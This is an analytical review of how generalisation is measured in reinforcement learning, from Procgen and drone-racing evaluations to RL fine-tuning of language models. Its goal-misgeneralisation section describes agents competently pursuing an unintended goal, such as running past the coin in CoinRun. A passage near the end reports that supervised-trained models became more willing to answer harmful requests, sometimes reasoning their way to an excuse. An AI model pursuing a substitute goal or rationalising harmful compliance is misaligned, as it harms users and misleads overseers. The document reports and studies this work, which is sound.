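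Researchers sometimes use a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, to judge whether training has finished. The maximum for 15 actions is ln 15, or about 2.71. With the cut-off of 2.0 that Keshari chose for the study, six of the eight games would count as unfinished, but in four of those six the sampled policy scored clearly above the floor on new levels. Between 32 and 66 percent of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects. High entropy is therefore a reason to compare the policy's score with the floor, but it isn't evidence that training failed.

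Keshari also examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the family that includes PPO). In nine, the line that runs the test doesn't specify a rule for choosing actions, so the researchers inherited sampling from a default or from the training code. This does not make their published results wrong, because sampling tests the policy that they trained, and none of the projects measured training and test scores by different procedures. But a reader of the papers may not know which rule produced the scores, and someone who repeats the test with the other rule could get very different ones.

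The study's agents were weak, with an average held-out score of 0.19 after 8 million steps, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. They were trained on 16 parallel games, whereas the code they were based on uses 64, and without that code's rescaling of rewards. A stronger policy often puts most of its probability on one action in each state, in which case the two rules usually choose the same action. The study covers half of the Procgen games and one algorithm, and Keshari chose the statistical tests only after seeing a first analysis of the same policies. However, the Heist result probably isn't caused by this set-up, since the held-out curve that Cobbe and colleagues published for the easy version also ends near 2.

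### Which policy, which levels and how many runs

A training run produces a series of policies, and experimenters have to choose which one to test. In six of the twelve projects, the reported test score is a running average over episodes played during training, so it doesn't describe any single policy. If the test score rises steadily from 4 to 6 over the averaging period, the average is about 5 even though the final policy scores 6. Saving one policy and testing it separately avoids this problem. It still matters when the policy is saved, because test scores can fall late in training, as they did for PPO with 50 mazes.

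The choice of test levels can also change the result. By default, Procgen draws its levels from an unseeded generator, so repeating a test of the same policy uses different levels. On Heist, Keshari compared the held-out returns of the two networks on three draws of levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore depended on the draw.

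More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. If returns vary between runs with standard deviation a and between episodes of one policy with standard deviation b, the standard error of the average over R runs with E independent episodes each is

√( a² / R + b² / (R × E) )

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 between training runs and 4 between episodes within a run. Three runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 1.18. Raising the number of episodes to 10,000 per run lowers it only to 1.15, while twelve runs with 100 episodes each lower it to 0.59. In BigFish, for example, the agents beat the floor in all six runs, but one network averaged 1.22 on new levels and the other 4.42, so the variation was too large for a firm conclusion. The same result would have been significant under a less strict test that did not correct for comparing eight games at once.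 Keshari therefore recommends choosing the tests before the analysis.

### Which instances represent the task

The Heist levels all came from one generator, but many applications have none, so researchers pick a few instances by hand. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this choice can be. The study trains a separate model for every instance, so it tests methods rather than frozen policies.

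The main example is traffic light control. An earlier benchmark had compared several methods on a handful of junctions. Jayawardana and colleagues built a family of 164 junctions from Salt Lake City, which differ in layout and traffic, and weighted each by how common its type is in the area. They scored the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple controller with fixed, untuned timings, so lower is better. IPPO, a reinforcement learning method, had scored well (0.84) at a single junction, but over the whole family it scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods and worse than the untuned timer. Two conventional controllers, one of them a tuned timer, beat all four reinforcement learning methods.

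This result shows that one junction was a poor basis for ranking methods. The paper warns against reading it as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for traffic lights. Testing on a single version also hid differences in the cart-and-pole task. Four methods all reached the best score of 1.0 on the default version, but some did worse than others across 576 versions with different physical settings. When a simulated drone had to fly through an obstacle course, two algorithms did equally well with one pair of obstacle lengths but differed by about 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, with another.

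Researchers tend to pick a random, typical or simplified instance of a task family. In three small control tasks, the simplified instances generally gave better scores than the rest of the family. Whiteson and colleagues described this as evaluation overfitting. A preference for instances on which training works is enough to cause it, even without bad intent.

Training a model for every instance takes a lot of compute, so Jayawardana and colleagues also tried estimating the overall score from a subset. The best of three approaches groups similar instances, trains on one representative of each group and gives its score the weight of the whole group. The estimates were reasonably accurate when half the family was used for training, but that still means 82 models per method for the junctions, before any repeated runs. The problem is much smaller for a frozen policy, because testing it on another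 instance takes no further training.

They also recommend showing how scores are distributed over the instances. An average success rate of 70 percent could come from a policy that succeeds 70 percent of the time on every instance, or from one that always succeeds on 70 percent of instances and never on the others. Someone installing the policy at a particular junction needs to know which kind of policy it is.

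### Combining success with quality

Drone racing shows why experimenters may want more than a success rate. A drone that completes a course slowly has succeeded, but it will lose the race. Raw reward doesn't solve the problem because its scale differs between tracks, and computing the best possible lap for every track would take too long. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, therefore define a *performance-weighted success score*:

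S = average over test tracks of (success × quality)

Success is 1 if the drone completes at least one lap without crashing and 0 otherwise. Quality is 1 divided by the fastest lap time in seconds. On 40 unseen tracks, their policy reached 0.1652, compared with 0.0222 for the previous best method.

The score is easy to compute and rises with both abilities, but it doesn't show how a policy earned it. A drone that finishes every track in 8 seconds scores 0.125, and so does one that finishes half the tracks in 4 seconds and crashes on the rest. These policies are very different for an owner whose drone may not survive a crash. Short tracks also count for more, since a 3-second lap adds twice as much as a 6-second one, so Green and colleagues use the score only for comparisons on the same set of tracks.

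They also report success rates of 69.8 percent for their policy and 2.4 percent for the rival. The rival's success rate is inconsistent with its score of 0.0222. If it completed 2.4 percent of tracks, that score would mean its laps took about 1.1 seconds, but its recorded laps on three named tracks took between 4.7 and 7.5 seconds. The two figures may describe different settings, since the success-rate comparison limited the rival's thrust, or they may count repeated attempts differently.

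The choice of test tracks favours the new policy too. The procedure that generated its training tracks also generated 31 of the 40 test tracks, so the test is mostly within-task for this policy but probably not for a rival trained on tracks produced another way. The score halved when random gate placement replaced that procedure in training, and part of that drop may come from a poorer match with the test tracks.

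Finally, the headline score is the maximum that the policy reached, and the researchers used the same score to compare settings for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They describe no separate validation tracks. Selecting results by test score overstates performance, as with the best values in KAGE-Bench. This can't plausibly explain a sevenfold lead, but it could matter for small effects, such as the 3 percent reduction in maximum score from switching training tracks at random. As in supervised learning, the remedy is to make these choices on a third set of instances, separate from the training and test sets.

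### Skill without the intended goal

Even if the experimenter has done all this properly, the return on a changed task may still be low. The agent may have lost the ability to act sensibly, or it may be competently pursuing a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second *goal misgeneralisation*.

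In one well-known experiment, agents trained on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps were then tested with the coin in random places. They still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level the coin had been at the end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward and training favoured neither.

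When the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere.

The within-task gap can't reveal this kind of failure. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let returns range from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal costs the agent any reward. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then has an average training return at most α below that of a perfect policy. If α is 1 percent and a perfect policy averages 1, this policy averages at least 0.99. Held-out levels from the same distribution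 contain the same 1 percent, so T and H are both close to the maximum and far above the random floor, and the gap between them is about zero.

In their experiments, a simulated mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of the training levels. In a similar maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1 percent of levels was enough to teach agents to seek the cheese. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

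To tell a wrong goal from lost skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took two further measurements. They measured the true return on levels where both goals call for the same behaviour, which shows whether the agent is competent there. On levels where the goals diverge, they also scored the agent by the suspected wrong goal, for example by giving it a point for reaching the corner. They never used this second reward in training. The combinations suggest different explanations:

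| True return, goals agree | True return, goals diverge | Return for the suspected goal, goals diverge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Any | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent kept its skill but pursues the suspected goal |
| High | Low | Low | The agent lost its skill, or pursues a goal nobody tested |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task well |

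In the two cheese mazes, agents with low true returns on levels where the true and suspected goals diverged had high returns for the suspected goal. These agents also did well on levels where the goals agreed, which suggests that they had learned the wrong goal.

These measurements need reference points because an agent can reach a goal by accident. The coin in CoinRun, for example, often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible.

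Experimenters also have to guess which wrong goal an agent has learned before they can score it. The CoinRun agents could have learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agents went through it in all 114 cases where they reached it. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

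"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the word may suggest more than is going on inside the agent. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent isn't choosing the end of the level over the coin. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. In a small grid, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-seeking for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. But the researchers had constructed these paths to represent the two failures, and the calculation quickly becomes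 intractable in larger environments.

A more practical approach is to offer the agent several objects and record what it does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, some in two stages with a different object in each. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Over 100 episodes per pair, they counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. A consistent choice suggests a preference, while an agent that often reaches neither object may have lost the skill or may lack interest in both.

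The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted this correctly for about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first training stage often persisted through the second, so the last reward an agent was trained on does not reliably predict what it will pursue.

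One also cannot assume in advance which feature an agent will follow. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

### A reporting checklist

- Declare the training distribution, the numbers of training instances and steps, and exactly what differs in any changed task.
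- Give the training, held-out and changed-task scores on one scale, and put test performance before the gaps.
- Measure the random floor on every set of instances with the same evaluation code.
- State whether the policy samples its actions or takes the most probable one, and use the same rule throughout.
- Name the saved policy that produced the scores, and use separate validation instances to select it and to tune settings.
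- Publish the test instances or their seeds, their weights and the number of episodes on each.
- Report the number of independent training runs and the spread between them, and choose the statistical tests beforehand.
- Show success and quality separately as well as in any combined score, and show how results vary across instances.
- When return falls on a changed task, record what the agent did instead, and test its skill where the intended and suspected goals agree.

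## What do the measures show for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, with the model as the policy. The model answers a question, or carries out a job by issuing commands and reading the results, and receives a reward if a program or another model judges the outcome correct. Each question or job is an instance, and a benchmark or an interactive environment serves as the task. Few benchmarks or environments use a generator to produce instances, so the held-out instances are usually set aside from a fixed collection.

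Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method in which the model attempts each question several times. GRPO scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts at a question get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

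Language models are pretrained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. A maths question held out from reinforcement learning may therefore closely resemble thousands that the model has already read, or even be one of them. "Unseen" means only that the question was not used in the reinforcement learning. Random text scores almost zero on most benchmarks, so a random policy is no longer a useful reference. A better reference is the *base model*, meaning whatever model the training run started from. For example, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) solved 88.4 percent of the school-level problems in the GSM8K benchmark before reinforcement learning and 91.7 percent after.

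The out-of-task gap, H − C, also means much less when the two tasks are as different as algebra and online shopping, because their scores have no common scale of difficulty. Subtracting the base model's score on the same instances from each score is more useful. This gives a within-task gain and an out-of-task gain, either of which can be negative.

### Training on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measure within-task generalisation by training two copies of a model. One learns from a benchmark's training split and the other, which they call the oracle, learns from the test split. Both then answer the test questions, and the *Oracle Performance Gap* is the oracle's relative advantage:

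OPG = (oracle's score − standard model's score) / oracle's score

The oracle's score is a training score, like T, and the standard model's score is a held-out score, like H. Both models answer the same questions, so the gap between their scores can't come from differences in question difficulty.

They used two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, their own collection of competition problems called DeepScaler, and HeadQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. The first three columns of scores are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

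| Benchmark and size | Base | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG, RL | OPG, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 22.45% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 4.75% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 16.50% |
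| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 25.00% |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 32.01% |

The last column covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Its gaps compare the oracle with a model trained on worked reasoning. A model trained on questions and answers without the reasoning did far worse, and using it instead would raise the gap for the 7B model on MATH from 35 to 63 percent.

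The supervised gaps are a poor basis for comparison, though, because in seven of the eight cases even the supervised oracle scored no higher than the base model. On MATH, the 7B oracle solved 64.2 percent of the problems it had trained on, compared with 68.8 percent before training. Supervised training mostly lowered these models' scores, and a large gap means that it lowered them less on the problems used in training.

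Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the near-zero gaps for reinforcement learning that these benchmarks can no longer show how well a method generalises. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning hardly changed some of the models. The 3B model gained only 2.4 points on MATH from training on either split, which leaves little room for a gap.

HeadQA is the best test of this explanation because the gains there were large. The 3B model gained 12 points and the 7B model gained 23, yet the gap was about half a percent. Training on the training split gave the two models 97 and 98 percent of the oracle's improvement over the base model. On GSM8K, the 3B model got only 81 percent of the oracle's improvement, although its gap of 1.07 percent also looks negligible.

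The two base scores for HeadQA match the supervised oracles' scores to the second decimal, and the larger model's base score is lower than the smaller model's. One column may have been copied by mistake, in which case the true gains could be different. It is safer to compare only the trained models. Those trained on a tenth of HeadQA's training split scored 4.3 and 2.3 points lower than those trained on all of it, so the models learned something from the extra questions that carried over to the test.

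I think the HeadQA result most naturally means that the models generalised well within the task. The oracles had not memorised their questions, since after five passes through the test split the 7B oracle still got 26 percent of the MATH problems and 57 percent of the DeepScaler problems wrong. A reward for a correct final answer gives the model much less information about a question than a written solution does, which probably slows memorisation. A gap near zero means the benchmark can't rank these methods by how much they overfit, but its held-out score may still be a sound estimate of performance on similar questions.

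The gap also depends on the number of training questions. With a tenth of them, it was between 3 and 7 percent on GSM8K and HeadQA, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe it as low at every size. With the full training splits, it stayed below 2 percent for a second algorithm, for a Llama model and on three further benchmarks that don't involve maths. They give no base scores for those extra tests, so some of these gaps could be small because training changed the scores little. Their error margins come from sampling each trained model's answers ten times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

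### Harder questions, distant questions and changed rules

The same paper includes three tests that can reveal differences an ordinary split would miss. In the first, another language model sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and the researchers trained a separate model on each level. The 7B models had similar averages over all levels, from 78.6 to 80.1 percent, but on level-5 problems the model trained on level 5 scored 64 percent and the one trained on level 1 scored 52 percent. The averages don't show this difference, but the 64 percent is a training score, since the model had practised those problems.

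In the experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, training on the hardest problems (level 5) did not improve results on the easiest (level 1), or the reverse. The level-5 model solved 94.5 percent of level-1 problems, compared with 95.5 percent for the base model. The level-1 model solved 52 percent of level-5 problems, the same as the base model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that skills learned on hard problems transfer to easy ones but not the other way round, because 94.5 percent is much higher than 52 percent. But that difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

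A second version with new problems gives better evidence that hard training helps, at least for the 3B model. The base model solved 22.5 percent of new level-5 problems, the model trained on level 1 solved 32.5 percent, and the one trained on level 5 solved 47.5 percent. If each level had 40 problems, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the models solved 9, 13 and 19 problems. For the 7B model, the corresponding scores were 50, 50 and 52.5 percent. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on this test set.

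The distribution test measures what happens as questions become less similar to the training questions. The researchers converted about 45,000 problems into vectors that represent their meaning, and trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster. They then sorted the rest into five groups by distance and tested 80 from each:

| Gain over base, in points | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
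|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

For the 7B model, the benefit of training clearly shrinks as problems get farther from the training set. The evidence that training hurt performance on the farthest problems is weaker, because the smaller model solved only three fewer of the 80 problems and the larger model two fewer. The 2,000 training problems were unusually alike, so training on a more varied set might generalise better.

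In the counterfactual test, a problem states a false rule and the model has to follow it. One problem says to find the number of divisors by adding one to each exponent in the prime factorisation, then summing the results instead of multiplying them. For 12, which is 2² × 3, the stated rule gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6. Since the question includes the new rule, a single policy could succeed under both the usual and the altered rules. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.8 percent on standard problems and 41.2 percent on altered ones. The 3B model's was 64.2 and 36.0 percent.

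Reviewers judged about 95 percent of a sample of 50 altered problems to be solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the difference. But there is no score for the base model on the altered problems. The models may have ignored stated rules at least as often before reinforcement learning, so the test shows a weakness but not that the training caused it.

### Gains in one environment, losses in another

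*Paying Less Generalization Tax* tested how well agents that act over many steps transfer between four text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), finding products in an online shop (WebShop), pushing a box to a target (Sokoban) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). The researchers trained an 8B Llama model in one environment for 150 updates and tested it in the others. They averaged the last four saved versions and ran each experiment with three seeds.

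Training on ALFWorld raised the success rate on that task from 25.8 to 73.0 percent. The success rate on WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.2 percent, while on Sokoban it rose slightly, from 12.5 to 14.0 percent. Testing only on ALFWorld would have shown the large improvement but not the drop on WebShop.

The original Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop, so the researchers first gave it 20 updates of reinforcement learning there, which brought it to 34.4 percent. Training on ALFWorld may therefore have made the model forget something it had only just learned, rather than damaged an ability it had from pretraining.

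Results from a second starting model support this interpretation. This model had also undergone supervised training on SciWorld demonstrations and on the earlier model's episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. After training on Sokoban, the first model's success on WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent, while the second's fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. The additional supervised training seems to have helped the second model retain its WebShop skill.

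The paper reports two different sets of WebShop success rates after training on ALFWorld. In the main results and two later tables, the rates are 15.2 percent for the first starting model and 30.5 percent for the second. In the table about supervised practice, they are 10.8 and 17.8 percent. The 10.8 is probably a copying error, because it is also the score on ALFWorld after training on WebShop. Success on WebShop fell by either set of figures, but the size of the fall for the second model depends heavily on which figure is right.

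For the second starting model, the main results and an experiment with longer training give these changes in percentage points:

| Training | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 150 updates | +60.6 | | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop, 150 updates | +28.7 | −4.9 | | −5.1 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban, 150 updates | +35.7 | −1.9 | −4.3 | | −5.0 | −3.7 |
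| SciWorld, 150 updates | +20.2 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | | −2.2 |
| Sokoban, 300 updates | +68.4 | −4.4 | −1.4 | | −8.3 | −4.7 |
| SciWorld, 240 updates | +41.8 | −5.0 | −4.7 | −2.3 | | −4.0 |

Every out-of-task gain is negative. Training on ALFWorld did the most harm to performance on other tasks, and training on SciWorld did the least. The researchers settled on two properties of the environments that could explain the order. One is how much text the agent has to read at each step, and the other is how long its episodes are, with failures counted as the maximum length. Sokoban and SciWorld rank fairly high on both. ALFWorld has much shorter descriptions, and WebShop has shorter episodes. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than ALFWorld, which simulates housework.

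ALFWorld also produced the largest within-task gain, but the size of the gain does not seem to explain all of the harm. In the longer runs, after 300 updates, training on Sokoban produced a larger gain than training on ALFWorld but a smaller average loss elsewhere (4.7 points compared with 6.7), so the environment itself seems to matter. The loss grew with longer training in both environments, so the amount of training matters too.

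Four environments are too few to establish which properties are responsible, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. They then added irrelevant text, such as descriptions of extra objects, to about half the training episodes. Total success in the other environments was higher with the extra text in all six comparisons. For the second starting model, the relative increases were 7, 33 and 6 percent. For the first, the paper reports increases of 33 to 43 percent, but applying its own formula to the success rates listed beside them gives 20 to 30 percent. The model ended up above its starting score in only one of the 15 out-of-task tests, so the extra text mostly made the drop in scores smaller.

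### Gains that carry over

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with a similar design. They trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Within-task gains ranged from 15 to 79 points. Out-of-task gains were positive for most training environments but averaged only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

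Training on ALFWorld raised the 7B Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas the Llama model's score fell. The Qwen model had not just been trained on WebShop, so it had no newly learned skill to forget. But models don't always forget a newly learned skill. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model fully on WebShop and then on a crafting game, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. A skill may survive better after long training than after 20 updates, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

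Transfer was much stronger when the interface stayed the same. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop jobs raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The hard jobs are out-of-task under the declared distribution, since training contained none of them, but their pages and commands were familiar. Training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, perhaps because both require good search queries.

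A result on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of jobs such as office automation and document analysis, also shows gains outside the training tasks. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses GRPO's problem with questions on which every attempt fails. When this happens, the method runs the job again, and the same model, now given the grading criteria, looks for decisive mistakes and rewrites those steps. Checks discard rewrites that reveal hidden information or that the model would have been very unlikely to produce unaided. If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failed attempts in the group.

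They selected 20 jobs that a 9B model rarely completed and generated eight variants of each for training, with different names, dates, numbers and documents. The original 20 jobs served as the test within the target families. Another 179 jobs came from families that contributed nothing to training:

| Model | Success, 20 target jobs | Success, 179 other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.25% | 54.34% |
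| GRPO | 52.50% | 56.56% |
| GRPO with corrected attempts | 85.00% | 62.92% |

In the trials used to select the 20 jobs, the base model had succeeded in only 3 of 60 attempts, or 5 percent. Jobs chosen because a model failed on them will include some where it was unlucky, so its score tends to rise on a second test even without training. Comparing the trained models with the 5 percent, instead of the base model's score on a fresh test, would have exaggerated their gains by about 21 points.

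The gain of 8.6 points on unseen families is about 15 of the 179 jobs, and GRPO's gain of 2.2 points is about 4. Chen, Ding and colleagues give no error margins for these figures. The unseen families also belong to the same benchmark, so this is a milder change than going from housework to shopping. Chen, Ding and colleagues suggest that the new method has essentially reached the ceiling on the other jobs, because some are impossible in the test environment. But they don't count the impossible jobs among the 179, so the ceiling is unknown.

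### Supervised and reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning sometimes harms other abilities, but the best-known comparison suggests that supervised training does worse. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11B Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed a rule in each for the test. In the game, the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to say "left" or "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

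| Test with the changed rule | Before | After RL | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are for whole games and the navigation scores are for single steps. In all four tests, reinforcement learning raised the score and further supervised training lowered it. But the gains on cards were only about 3 points, and the model still failed most games. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already had some supervised training, so the tests don't compare two pure methods. Chu and colleagues found that this first stage stabilised the format of the model's answers, which reinforcement learning needed.

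The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent may be due more to answer format than to navigation ability. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when only "left" and "right" are allowed will score close to zero even if it can still navigate. Two later studies make this explanation more plausible. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained an 8B Llama model on a single task and tested it on a wider set. The model scored below its base score after all three recipes that included supervised training, and above it after all three that used only reinforcement learning. The losses came from garbled outputs, which counted as zero, and adding reinforcement learning after supervised training did not fix the problem. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), supervised training sharply reduced a 1.5B model's performance on simple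 tool-use tasks when both the format and the content changed, but not when only the content changed.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to models trained on maths and tested on other subjects, and also found that reinforcement learning preserved more general ability than supervised training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that the supervised models in such comparisons had not trained for long enough. They trained a 14B model on 20,480 maths questions with long, verified solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but little or no better elsewhere, as in earlier comparisons. With eight passes, scores on several other benchmarks first dipped, then recovered and passed the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent and graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3 percent.

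The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training the same model on a different, lower-quality set of maths solutions lowered its coding score to 20.4 percent. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised its coding score to 43.8 percent and its science score to 53.0 percent. That game is similar to Chu and colleagues' card game, so supervised training on toy arithmetic does not always produce narrow memorisation. Ren and colleagues think the model learns habits such as checking its work and abandoning a bad approach. With these habits, the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning its way to an excuse.

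Ren and colleagues also compared two ways of using 640 updates with the same batch size. Eight passes through 2,560 questions gave 59.9 percent in science, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8 percent. Repetition helped more, probably because long solutions are hard to learn from in one pass. In the Procgen games, by contrast, a wider variety of levels usually helped more than extra practice on each.

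This study undermines the general claim that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Chu and colleagues' result holds for short answers in a fixed format, and other results depend on the training solutions, the length of training and the strength of the base model. The study doesn't show that supervised training generalises better than reinforcement learning, because its main experiments don't include a matched reinforcement-learning run. Its training solutions also came from a larger 32B model, which gave the supervised model help that a model learning from its own attempts doesn't get.

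### Do within-task gains predict out-of-task gains?

Within-task gains don't reliably predict out-of-task gains when comparing models trained in different environments. In the table for the four text environments, the correlation between the gain in the training environment and the average change in the other environments is −0.91 for the runs of 150 updates, so larger gains went with larger losses. In Xi and colleagues' five environments, the correlation is weakly positive, at 0.25 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only four or five environments, and their signs differ between the two sets of environments.

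Gains in different environments are not comparable. Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained 65 points on ALFWorld and 15 on SearchQA, but ALFWorld may simply leave more room for quick improvement. The effect of training in one environment on the score in another can also reverse with model size. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered the 7B model's from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model getting used to BabyAI's list of available actions at every step, but the 3B model had the same list and improved.

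Comparisons within one environment avoid the problem of scale, but their results are also mixed. On Claw-Eval, the method with the larger gain on the target jobs also had the larger gain on the others. Ren and colleagues' four training sets for the 14B model rank in the same order on a maths test as on the average of coding, science and general knowledge. In both cases, the models compared had the same starting point, and the tests had much in common with the training.

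Sokoban provides a counterexample. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* also reports results for agents trained to act without first writing out their reasoning. After 150 updates, these agents had gained 60.7 points on Sokoban, compared with 35.7 for agents that reasoned, but they did worse in all three other environments. Agents that reasoned and trained for 300 updates had a similar Sokoban gain of 68.4 points, yet they averaged 21.4 percent in the other environments, compared with 14.3 percent for those that didn't reason. Some of this difference may come from having to act without reasoning during the test rather than from the training, which can't be checked because the paper doesn't give the starting model's score without reasoning.

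A large within-task gain therefore shows that the training worked on that task, but not whether other abilities improved or declined. To find out, developers have to test the model before and after training on the other tasks they care about, in the formats those tasks will use. The models trained by reinforcement learning in these studies had between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters, and the BabyAI result is a reason not to assume that larger models would behave the same way.
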